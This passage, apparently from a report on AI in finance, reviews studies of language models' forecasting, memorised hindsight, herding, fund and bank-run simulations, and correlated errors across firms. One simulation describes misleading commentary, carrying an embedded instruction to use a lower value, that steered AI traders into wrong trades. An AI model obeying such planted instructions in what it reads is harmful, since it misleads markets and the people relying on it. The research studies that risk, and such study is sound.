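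Cao and colleagues then gave the machine the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. In the draft, this combined model beat the AI alone in 55.8% of forecasts. It helped most where the analysts had done relatively well, including with distressed firms. Cao and colleagues called an error extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same firm over the previous three years. In the published version, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's, according to Maryland Smith Research.

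A program combined the forecasts, learning from past data how much weight to give the human ones. No analyst reviewed the model's forecast and decided whether to overrule it. The result therefore supports feeding human judgements into a model, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer improves a model's output.

### Models that remember the crisis

Cao and colleagues trained their own models, so they could control the training data. A commercial language model has been trained on much of what people wrote before its cut-off date. If someone asks it to judge a bank's prospects as of June 2008, it may reproduce what it learned about the financial crisis that September instead of making a forecast.

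Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, set out the difficulty formally. To test whether a model could have foreseen events after date $t$, a researcher wants $f_t(q)$, the answer to question $q$ from a model whose training text stops at $t$. The researcher can only observe $f_T(q)$, the answer from a model whose training text runs to a later date $T$. The test is safe only if later knowledge makes no difference:

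$$f_t(q)=f_T(q)$$

Extracting a company's name or its reported profit usually meets this condition, but judging tone or forecasting does not. Even listing the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call fails to meet it, because what a model counts as a risk depends partly on information about what went wrong in 2008.

This weakens the evidence for SPOT, the news indicator in the previous section. The model that scored its articles dates from July 2024, so it may have flagged an article expressing worry in the summer of 2008 more readily because its training data covered the crash that followed. The same problem could have affected all of SPOT's peaks up to 2022, but not the increases in 2025 and 2026, which came after the model's release.

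Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o recalls economic statistics. They gave it only the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the value. For dates from 1990 to October 2023, when its training text ends, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the monthly unemployment rate and 0.15 points for quarterly GDP growth. For later dates, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points.

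Telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 did not work. The researchers gave it this instruction and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters up to its actual training cut-off, but 40% of the time for quarters after that cut-off. The 40% figure covers only about five quarters, so it probably means two right answers, but the lack of any drop after 2010 is clear enough.

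According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, a model's poor forecast of a past event is no more informative than a good one, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the answer. They also prove that training a model to "forget" does not solve the problem unless someone can inspect its internals, since the model may still contain the information and have only learned to keep it out of its answers.

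A model's memory can also be inaccurate in ways that matter for forecasting. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, recalled inflation and unemployment well as far back as the Second World War, but missed many of the short-term swings in GDP growth. Statistical agencies revise GDP figures, sometimes years later, and the model's answers mixed the revised figures with the first published one, which was all an economist had at the time. Later values also seemed to influence its estimates even when the researchers told it to ignore them. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2007 may therefore rely on data that nobody had then.

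### Masked names and training cut-offs

Removing names and dates from a document may not stop the model from connecting it with later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the company, people, places, dates and numbers in an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Calls from the largest banks are probably just as easy to recognise.

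*Supervisory screening with large language models*, a BIS bulletin from August 2026, describes a procedure for checking the terms of certain bank bonds against capital rules. The validation used anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, and the procedure found differences that later mattered in legal disputes. Comparing two texts leaves less room for hindsight than forecasting does, but a model that recognised Credit Suisse might still draw on training data about which clauses had ended up in dispute.

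Two older studies of GPT-4 show why it is also worth testing models on data from near or after their training cut-off. In *Financial Statement Analysis* (2024), researchers at the University of Chicago gave GPT-4 anonymous company accounts, and it predicted the direction of future earnings better than financial analysts did. They deny that memory explains this. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024), Li, Tu and Zhou had GPT-4 forecast earnings from press releases issued around the time of its cut-off, and its forecasts were significantly less accurate than the analysts'. Memory would produce this pattern, but so might the differences between the two tasks.

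Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, compared results before and after the cut-off for trading agents built on five models, using 598 earnings announcements by large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. In a separate memory test, GPT-5.6 Luna received only a company's stock-market code and the dates. It gave the correct direction of the share price's reaction for 59.2% of announcements before its cut-off and 53.3% of those after it.

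Returns followed the same pattern. When an agent based on Google's Gemini knew the company's name, it gained 0.33% per announcement before the model's cut-off and lost 0.26% per announcement after it. None of the agents beat the simple strategy of buying before every announcement. Testing the Gemini agent only on named companies from earlier years would have suggested that it was good at interpreting earnings.

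Researchers can also keep old versions of models and use them as records of what was known at the time, as Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) did in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*. Other researchers train new models only on text from before a chosen date. These models can be tested on older events, but Crane and colleagues note that they are less capable and much smaller than commercial models. We may therefore learn little from the results about the models that supervisors would use.

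Waiting to test a model on systemic crises that occur after the cut-off is hardly practical, because a country could go decades without one and the model would be obsolete long before then.

### Forecasts made before the answer exists

The surest way to prevent a model from relying on memory is to collect its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatMacro* with ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation. When they asked it to pretend to forecast from a past date, its results looked comparable to standard benchmarks, but its forecasts of inflation not yet known were largely inaccurate and out of date.

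Better tools may help with the second problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models search the web. Every hour, the models estimated 16 American economic statistics, such as GDP growth and unemployment, before their official release. For figures released between December 2025 and May 2026, the researchers compared these estimates with the median forecast of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg.

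Some statistics matter more to investors than others, so the researchers used each forecast to predict how share prices would move when the official figure came out. If $E_m$ is the sum of a model's squared errors in these predictions and $E_c$ is the same sum for the economists' median forecast, the score is

$$\frac{E_c-E_m}{E_c+E_m}$$

A positive score means the model did better than the economists. GPT-5 scored 0.004, which is effectively a tie, and the other models scored somewhat below zero. The models tended to do better than the economists on production and housing, and worse on prices and consumer spending. Two measures of inflation and one of retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

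A later test, in July and August 2026, suggests what was going wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone scored −0.080. It departed too far from the economists' forecast, predicting surprises more than 1.5 times as large as those that occurred, and got their direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model, with one doing research and another checking it, scored 0.020. The team stayed closer to the economists' forecast and got the direction right 54% of the time. Two months of releases is a small sample, but it is plausible that forecasters who are only slightly better than chance at predicting the direction of the experts' errors should not stray far from the experts' forecast.

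These are forecasts of routine statistics, which come out on a fixed date and rarely move far from the last figure. None of the 2026 studies here tests whether a language model is better than a person at judging a loan applicant or foreseeing a banking crisis.

### Who does better at what

Other 2026 studies examine written investment advice. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), professional analysts' reports were deeper and more coherent than those of AI research agents, although the best agent stated its assumptions more clearly than the analysts did. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities supervisor, found recurring reasoning failures, including basic financial misconceptions, in stock predictions by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Most of the models in the table below predate the strongest ones of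 late 2026, so the results that favour people may become outdated sooner than the others.

| Task | Who does better | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in a long report | Models come close to economists | Ganum and Atashbar: about 80% agreement on factual questions, models from 2024–25 | Fairly firm for agreement, but accuracy is unknown |
| Judging the quality of a risk analysis | Probably people, because models pass too many weak reports | Ganum and Atashbar: 71–75% agreement in 2024, much lower for earlier years | Moderate, because the economists are the only standard |
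| Forecasting share prices a year ahead | Machine, narrowly | Cao and colleagues: 54.5% of comparisons, 2001–2018 | Firm for that period, but the methods are old |
| The same, for firms in distress or with few physical assets | People do relatively better | Cao and colleagues | Moderate, from one large study |
| The same, with human forecasts as an input to the machine | The combination | Cao and colleagues: fewer extreme errors than either alone | Moderate, and not a test of human review |
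| Forecasting company earnings | Analysts in most tests | Wang, Ji and colleagues; Li and colleagues; *Financial Statement Analysis* disagrees | Mixed, with small or old models and possible memory effects |
| Trading around earnings announcements | Neither: no AI agent beat a simple rule | Wang: five models, November 2026 | Fairly firm for large American companies |
| Estimating economic statistics before release | Tie overall, economists ahead on inflation | Zhao and colleagues: live test of GPT-5 and others | Free of memory effects, but few releases |
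| Writing investment research | Analysts, on depth and coherence | *Deep FinResearch Bench* | Tentative |
| Foreseeing a systemic crisis | Unknown for language models | Past crises are in their training text | No clean test exists |

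## Do machines herd less than people?

The previous section's tests mostly judged forecasters on their own. In a market, traders can also watch each other, and a trader who sees everyone else selling may sell too, despite having good reasons to hold. Setting aside one's own information to follow others is called herding. When traders herd, prices stop incorporating what they know, and a price based on a few early trades can reverse suddenly.

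### When it pays to follow the crowd

Herding is rational if other people's trades reveal more than the trader's own information does, but irrational if it lowers the trader's expected profit, as when someone buys a share only because they fear missing out. A 1998 model by the economists Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky shows when each case applies.

In the model, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. They act one at a time, and each can buy, sell or do nothing while the others watch. They trade with a market maker, who sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far.

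The arithmetic is easiest with odds. At a price of $p$, the odds that the share is worth 100 are $p/(100-p)$. By Bayes' rule, a good signal multiplies these odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a bad signal multiplies them by 3/7.

Suppose everyone knows that there is news about the share and that every trader has a signal. If the first trader buys, they must have had a good signal, so the odds rise from 1 to 7/3 and the price rises from 50 to 70. If the next trader has a bad signal, their odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so they value the share at 50 and sell at 70. Since the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, only a trader's own signal can make their valuation differ from it, so herding is never profitable in this market.

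It can pay if the market maker is unsure whether there is any news. Suppose the probability of news, $\rho$, is 0.15. Without news, the share is worth 50 and people trade at random, perhaps because they need cash. With news, a share $\mu$ = 0.95 of traders have a signal, and the rest trade at random. The market maker therefore thinks that any given trade comes from an informed trader with a probability of only $\rho\mu$, about 0.14. Random traders buy a third of the time, so a buy multiplies the market maker's odds by

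$$\frac{0.7\rho\mu+\frac{1}{3}(1-\rho\mu)}{0.3\rho\mu+\frac{1}{3}(1-\rho\mu)}\approx 1.17$$

Two buys raise the price only to about 58. But traders with a signal know there is news, because otherwise they would not have one. For them $\rho$ is 1, and the same formula gives 2.26 for each buy. After two buys, their odds are 2.26 × 2.26, or about 5.1. A bad signal reduces this to about 2.2, which makes the share worth about 69. A trader with a bad signal should therefore buy at 58.

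| Trades so far | Price, news certain | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Price, news uncertain | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| One buy | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| Two buys | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |

(A market maker who also revised the 15% after each trade would charge about 60 after two buys, and herding would still pay.)

From then on, each trader buys regardless of their own signal, so the trades no longer reveal anything new. Economists call this an information cascade. It can start in the wrong direction. If nearly all traders are informed, the probability that the first two-trade lead is in the wrong direction is about 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or 16%. The herd may not last, because the market maker raises the price after each buy, and eventually a trader with a bad signal again has good reason to sell.

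### Thirty-two professionals in London

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, recreated this market in a laboratory with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. They played in four groups of eight, first with certain news and then with uncertain news. In each of eight periods, a computer chose one person who had not yet traded. Participants earned £70 for taking part, plus or minus £1 for every three units of trading profit or loss.

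Trading records show what people did but not what they knew, so they usually can't reveal whether someone ignored private information. Cipriani and Guarino avoided this problem by asking participants, before they received a private signal, what they would do if it was good and what they would do if it was bad. Someone who would buy in both cases was ignoring the signal.

The professionals seldom herded when news was certain, and some traded against the crowd, which the theory does not predict. The professionals herded more when news was uncertain, but Cipriani and Guarino found that the increase was smaller than the theory predicts.

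Evidence from a real market is similar. *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012) fitted a version of the model to the order in which people bought and sold shares in Ashland, an American company, during 1995. On days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders bought against their own information and 4% sold against it. Herding still moved the price away from its level without herding by an average of 4% of the share's expected value. These figures cover one company in one year and depend on the model being right, but they suggest that herding can distort prices even when few traders do it.

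### Language models in the same market

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated the London experiment with language models instead of people. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each market had eight copies of one model, and the researchers averaged the results over the four models.

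Their headline result is that the models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. More detailed figures come from the 2026 revision by Hansen and Lee:

| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
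| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – with the crowd (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| – against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

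(In the remaining cases of the same trade on either signal, earlier buys and sells were level, so there was no crowd to follow. Hansen and Lee estimated the split for people by simulation.)

The "about 20%" figure for people comes from the market with certain news, where it was 19%. When news was uncertain, it was 12%. Both figures include trades against the crowd as well as herding. The professionals herded in only about 5–6% of their decisions and the models in none, so the difference is real but small.

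The models behind these averages also differed widely. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signals fully in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 did so in 37% and Nova Pro in 38%, both less often than people. Each model made about 256 decisions in each market, but eight copies faced the same price at the same time, so the decisions covered only 32 situations. The percentages are therefore less precise than a sample of 256 independent decisions would make them.

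### The right trade for the wrong reason

Hansen and Lee asked the models to explain each decision. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the model valued the share using its own signal, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and ignored all the earlier trades. The explanations may not show how the models reached their decisions, but they are consistent with what the models did.

When news is certain, two buys raise the price to 84. A trader who thinks the share is worth at most 70 will then trade against the crowd, selling whether the signal is good or bad. After a single buy, the price is 70, so this trader sees no profit in buying on a good signal and does nothing. The two Claude models often made both mistakes. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52, and a model bought on a bad signal because it valued the share at 30. Given that price and a bad signal, the share was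 worth about 7.

The same rule looks almost perfect when news is uncertain, because the price moves so little. The price stays between 30 and 70 unless the numbers of buys and sells differ by six, so a trader who ignores history will nearly always buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned better than people. In one case, the price was 62 after four buys and a sell. Claude 3.7 would have sold on a bad signal because it valued the share at 30, although the earlier trades made it worth 83.

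People missed most of these opportunities too. Herding would have been the more profitable choice in about 40% of their decisions, but they herded in about 4%. This reluctance reduces the trader's profit but helps the market as a whole, because each trade that follows a private signal adds information to the price.

A bank would presumably not deploy a trading model that forgoes this much profit. Hansen and Lee therefore ran a version in which they used the prompt to tell the models whenever following the herd was the best choice. With uncertain news, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none. The share of decisions in which herding was the best choice also rose, from 37% to 82%, because each herding trade widened the gap between buys and sells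 and so gave the next trader more reason to herd.

This version tests whether a model follows advice, and no real trader has an adviser who knows the right answer. But training a model for profit could change its behaviour in the same way. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 consecutive trades by traders who behaved like the prompted models. By the end, the price was within 0.13 of the share's true value in three-quarters of the runs, but in the worst run it was wrong by 99.99, nearly the maximum possible. Supervisors care most about the worst outcomes, so faster and more accurate prices in a typical run may not justify the risk of such a large error.

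### When green means bad

The London experiment used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. Replacing these with green and red made little difference to the models. Hansen and Lee then reversed the colours, so that red meant good and green meant bad, and explained this in the instructions. With uncertain news, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 99% to 51%.

Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones. Llama 3 often bought on either signal and sometimes followed the herd. Its explanations described green as encouraging even while identifying it as the bad signal. Nova Pro mostly followed its signals, and Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected. The weakness may therefore be fading in newer models.

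It still matters how a model handles information that means the opposite of what it usually does. For example, weak employment figures sometimes raise share prices because investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates. A model that has learned to treat weak figures as bad news could make Claude 3.5's mistake in a real market, and every copy of it could do so at the same time.

Other changes had less effect. The models did not herd when Hansen and Lee told them to act like people driven partly by greed and fear, or when they extended each round to 20 trades. Raising the promised pay from a third of a pound per unit of profit to a million pounds also changed very little, which is unsurprising because the models would not receive any money.

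### A discussant's objections

Haoyang Liu discussed the paper at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and CEMLA, an association of central banks. Liu called the analysis very thorough but doubted that its results carry over to real markets.

The most serious doubt arises because the experiment gives each trader a private signal, while almost everything an AI system reads is public. If a hundred funds use models that read the same company reports, it is unclear what private information a model could ignore, and so what would count as herding. Hansen and Lee accept part of this, warning that if traders also use AI to interpret news, their signals may become more alike and their trades more correlated. This could happen even if AI traders herd as little as they did in the experiment.

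Liu also asked whether the models had learned not to herd from the finance professionals whom AI companies pay to help train them. If so, the result would reflect a choice by the developers, and other developers could choose differently. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment, which has been public since 2008, and the prompt named the university laboratory that ran it. The models' mistakes make this less likely, because a model that had learned the theory should have identified when herding was the better choice.

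A third objection is that the human results predate 2009, and professionals may have changed since. Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues (2020), in *Trading by Professional Traders*, provide a more recent comparison from a different kind of laboratory market. London traders and portfolio managers kept prices fairly close to the asset's true value and did not produce the bubbles that earlier experiments had found among students. They also pooled their private information better than students did. This does not measure herding, but it suggests that experienced traders are a demanding standard. (Another team did see bubbles among financial professionals, not all of whom traded for a living.)

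Finally, Liu would have liked a test of people working with AI, since many firms will use it that way. Hansen and Lee simulated a market that was half people and half models, and prices still approached the true value quickly when news was certain. But the simulation kept each group's behaviour fixed, so it cannot show how a trader's decisions would change after reading a model's advice. Liu suggested that the paper might be more convincing as a study of human bias in machines than of financial stability. The reversed colours are stronger evidence that models inherit human bias than the low rate of herding is that they would make the financial system safer.

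### A run on a mutual fund

Investors can also move together without ignoring any information. In a run, each investor withdraws money because they expect the others to. Anand and colleagues simulated runs with Q-learning programs and language models, and described the results in the ECB's May 2026 research bulletin.

Each AI investor holds shares in a mutual fund and must choose between redeeming them now for a small but certain payment and staying for a larger one later. If many redeem, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. In *Ex Machina*, the full paper behind the bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues derive what perfectly rational investors would do. Everyone should redeem if the fund's investments are weak enough and stay if they are strong enough. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor does best by doing what the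 others do.

A Q-learning program has no description of the game to reason from. It keeps a running estimate, $Q(a)$, of what each action $a$ pays, and corrects the estimate each time it tries the action. In the simplest case, where an action does not affect later rounds, the rule is

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the program has just received, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

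As an invented example, suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 with 80% probability and nothing if the fund defaults. Staying is better because it pays 1.6 on average. If the program has learned this average and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a single default reduces its estimate for staying to 1.6 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.6) = 0.8. That is less than 1, so the program starts to redeem. It then stays only in its occasional random trials, so it has few chances to correct its estimate.

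Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, and Anand and colleagues illustrate it with Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. In their simulations with default risk, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund's investments were strong. They coordinated very well, but on an outcome bad for all of them. When there was no default risk and they fully knew the fund's condition, they settled on a sharp cut-off between staying and redeeming that fits the theory.

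The language models received a written description of the game. They never redeemed when the fund was strong, and default risk made no real difference, because they reasoned about average payments and had no bad experiences to learn from. They were less predictable in the middle range, where identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and others stayed.

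Giving each language model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength made their predictions more alike. If all the investors know the fund's exact condition, nothing favours everyone staying over everyone redeeming. With private estimates, an investor whose estimate is low can infer that others probably have low estimates too and are therefore more likely to redeem. In theory, this reasoning leads everyone to redeem below the same cut-off, and the language models' decisions came close to it. Even with private estimates, some Q-learning investors kept redeeming when everyone would have done better by staying.

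In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, one of the four researchers, said that language models offer more stability but less predictability. For a fund manager deciding how much cash to hold, partial redemptions are easier to survive than a full run but harder to plan for. Kazinnik also suggested changing how Q-learning programs learn so that their estimates better reflect the full range of outcomes. A firm has good reason to do this because the excessive redemptions cost its own investors money.

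The experiment compares the machines with theory rather than with people, so it cannot show whether machines or people would run sooner. Kazinnik gave this interview in October 2025, so the language models are also at least a year old. The contrast between the two designs is the result most likely to last. A supervisor who knows only that a fund's investors "use AI" does not know whether to expect them to rush out together or to split between leaving and staying.

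### Shared news, real money and repeated decisions

These experiments leave out several features of real markets. In the herding experiment, the signals are independent, so one trader's mistake tends to offset another's. Real traders read the same news. If a misleading article persuades eight models to sell, the price falls just as it would with a herd, although none of the eight has looked at what the others are doing. (Copies of a model can also make the same choice without any news, as Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, found in a game that rewards being in the minority.)

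News also contains other people's opinions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, compares Hansen and Lee's result with evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when their prompts include them. It notes that no one has tested which tendency is stronger in live markets.

Real money affects people more than it affects models. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else may keep their job, while one who loses it alone may not, so following the crowd can be sensible for the manager even when it is bad for the clients. A language model has no career to protect, but the people who choose it, write its instructions and can switch it off do, so they still have motives to herd. A trader who has bought shares on credit may also have to sell when the price falls, whatever their signal, and neither experiment includes that pressure.

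The herding experiment's most important omission may be repetition. Each trader trades once per round, and no trade can change what the share is really worth. In a bank run, each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors a better reason to leave. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates such a bank with fifteen depositors, all copies of the same language model, who decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. The depositors cannot communicate, but they can see the bank's condition as of the previous round.

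The bank could have survived if enough depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs of the test, and in every run with four of the seven models. The models came from six families, including GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. In a similar test, lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, which defaulted in 83% of runs.

These results look much worse than those from the mutual fund, but part of the difference may come from the experiment's design. Fu and colleagues set the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail. They also asked each model for a probability of withdrawing, then drew its action at random using that probability. A depositor who reports a probability of only 5% each round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds, so even small probabilities can eventually lead to the bank's failure. The study ran only five simulations per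 model and had no human depositors for comparison.

Even so, the language models' calm in the mutual fund does not guarantee calm in a bank that weakens from round to round. Fu and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the runs. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Letting the bank pay depositors to stay also helped, but the payments added to the bank's debts, and fewer depositors committed early. Across the different arrangements, the bank survived when many depositors committed before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

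## What happens when many institutions rely on similar models

If a hundred funds use the same model and it misjudges the same news, they can all sell within the same minute without watching one another. This is correlated error, the tendency of several judges or models to be wrong in the same way at the same time, whether or not they copy one another. The sell-off isn't herding, because no fund has set aside its own information to follow the rest.

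Correlated error is hard to see from inside a single firm, because the firm's own error rate can be the same whether or not other firms make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose each of the thirty banks from the first section has a 5% chance each year that its model badly underestimates its property losses. On average, 1.5 banks a year will get it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more get it wrong in the same year is about one in a million. If all thirty use the same model and data, the average is still 1.5, but about one year in twenty all thirty get it wrong and are short of capital together, and in the other years none do.

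### How firms come to act alike

The simplest cause of similarity is a shared model, as when two banks buy the same credit-scoring product or send their questions to the same language model. Models from different developers can also resemble each other, because their developers trained them on much the same text. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

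Firms can also use different models but feed them the same data. If a credit bureau wrongly records that a large company missed a payment, every lender that buys the bureau's data may downgrade the company that day. A vendor can have a similar effect by changing a setting in software that forty banks use.

Risk limits can push firms into the same trade even when their models disagree. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of shares that move by 2% on a typical day, and its rules cap the typical daily gain or loss at £2 million. If the market becomes twice as volatile, the fund has to sell half its shares, even if its model rates them as cheap. Twenty such funds would together sell £1 billion, which could raise volatility again and force more sales. Ross and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated market. Their AI traders all started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their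 limits at similar times. This was the main reason different model families behaved alike.

### The error that averaging leaves behind

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large market. To see how much correlation weakens this effect, suppose $N$ models have errors $e_1,\dots,e_N$. Each error averages zero over many cases and has variance $s^2$. Any two errors have correlation $r$, so their covariance is $rs^2$.

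The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair. Taking the average divides the sum by $N$ and therefore its variance by $N^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Ns^2+N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-r)s^2}{N}+rs^2$$

Adding more models, like adding decision trees to an early-warning model, shrinks only the first term. The total cannot fall below the second term, $rs^2$, however many models there are.

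Ross and colleagues estimated the floor for language models that make trading decisions. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies that $r$ is about 0.48. The average of ten such models would have a variance of 0.0011 + 0.010, or about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 for ten independent models. Even an unlimited number of these models would do no better than about two independent ones, since 0.021/0.010 is 2.1. Any bias the models shared would add to the error, because the formula covers only variance.

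### Do more capable models think more alike?

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model on each scenario five times and averaged its trades.

For each model, they then fitted a line that predicts the size of a trade from the price gap, and used it to split each trade into a predicted part and a remainder. If the line predicts a purchase of 24 shares and the model buys 30, the remainder is 6. They treated the predicted part as corrective, because it pushes the price towards the true value. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, they calculated how strongly the remainders were correlated.

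The remainders were more alike for pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Ability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in this similarity between pairs, depending on the test, but sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlation.

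That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. They list two models each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of those eight include only three pairs from the same provider, too few to show that the provider doesn't matter. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the correlations provide less evidence than 21 independent measurements would.

A remainder isn't necessarily a mistake either, because it includes the model's reaction to the analysts' views. Two capable models may react alike because those views are informative. A weaker model may also answer more erratically, which would lower its correlation with other models even if its underlying tendencies were the same. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026. If correlation does rise with capability, it is probably higher among the stronger models of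 late 2026.

If the floor rises with capability, a change that helps every firm could harm the system as a whole. Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms replace old models with a variance of 0.030 and a correlation of 0.3 with new ones that have a variance of 0.020 and a correlation of 0.6. Each firm has a good reason to switch, because its model's variance falls by a third. But the floor for the whole system rises from 0.009 to 0.012. A firm that kept its old model for the sake of variety would bear all of that model's extra variance and get only a small share of the benefit, so firms are unlikely to preserve variety on their own.

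### One market with good information and bad

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders are copies of one language model and get an imprecise signal of the true value. The rest are "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The price rises when traders are net buyers and falls when they are net sellers. The researchers measured the price's average distance from the true value.

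The distance between the price and the true value shrank steadily as language models replaced noise traders. When every trader was a model, it averaged 1.3 to 2.1 points. The models that traded more for each point of mispricing kept the price closer to the true value.

In another version, all the traders received eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25–30%. When the true value jumped to 120, a trader who believed this would have estimated it at 84 to 96, and sold at a price of 100 instead of buying. When all the traders were language models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as when all were noise traders.

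| Model | Average distance from true value, no commentary | Trades in the right direction, neutral commentary | Trades in the right direction, misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Flash-Lite | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, did worst in both versions. With three models and only three to five runs of each market, this may be chance. It may also be because the commentary included an instruction for the traders to use the lower value, which a model that follows instructions well would be more likely to obey.

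The baseline is weak. Noise traders have no information, so replacing them with traders who see a rough estimate of the true value should improve the price. Noise traders also ignore all commentary, including false commentary. A market of human professionals would be a more useful comparison. Prices also became more volatile as the models' share grew, even with neutral commentary, although some of that volatility is the price following jumps in the true value.

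Each of these markets contained copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show whether mixing models would have limited the damage. Variety would probably have helped less than usual, because the misleading commentary reached every trader. Ross and colleagues explain why by dividing the variance of the remainders into a part common to everyone, a part common to each model family, and a part specific to each trader. If these are 4, 3 and 3 units, a very large market with one family has a floor of 4 + 3 = 7 units. With five equally common families, the floor is 4 + 3/5 = 4.6. Adding more families can't lower it below 4, the part common to everyone, and false news that everyone reads increases that part.

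### Faster crises or steadier markets

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm markets in ordinary times but to make severe crises faster and more violent. When a bank or fund fears for its survival, it stops maximising profit and faces a simpler choice between running and staying. If it runs, it should run first, because those who sell late get worse prices. AI shortens the time needed to decide and act, so Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

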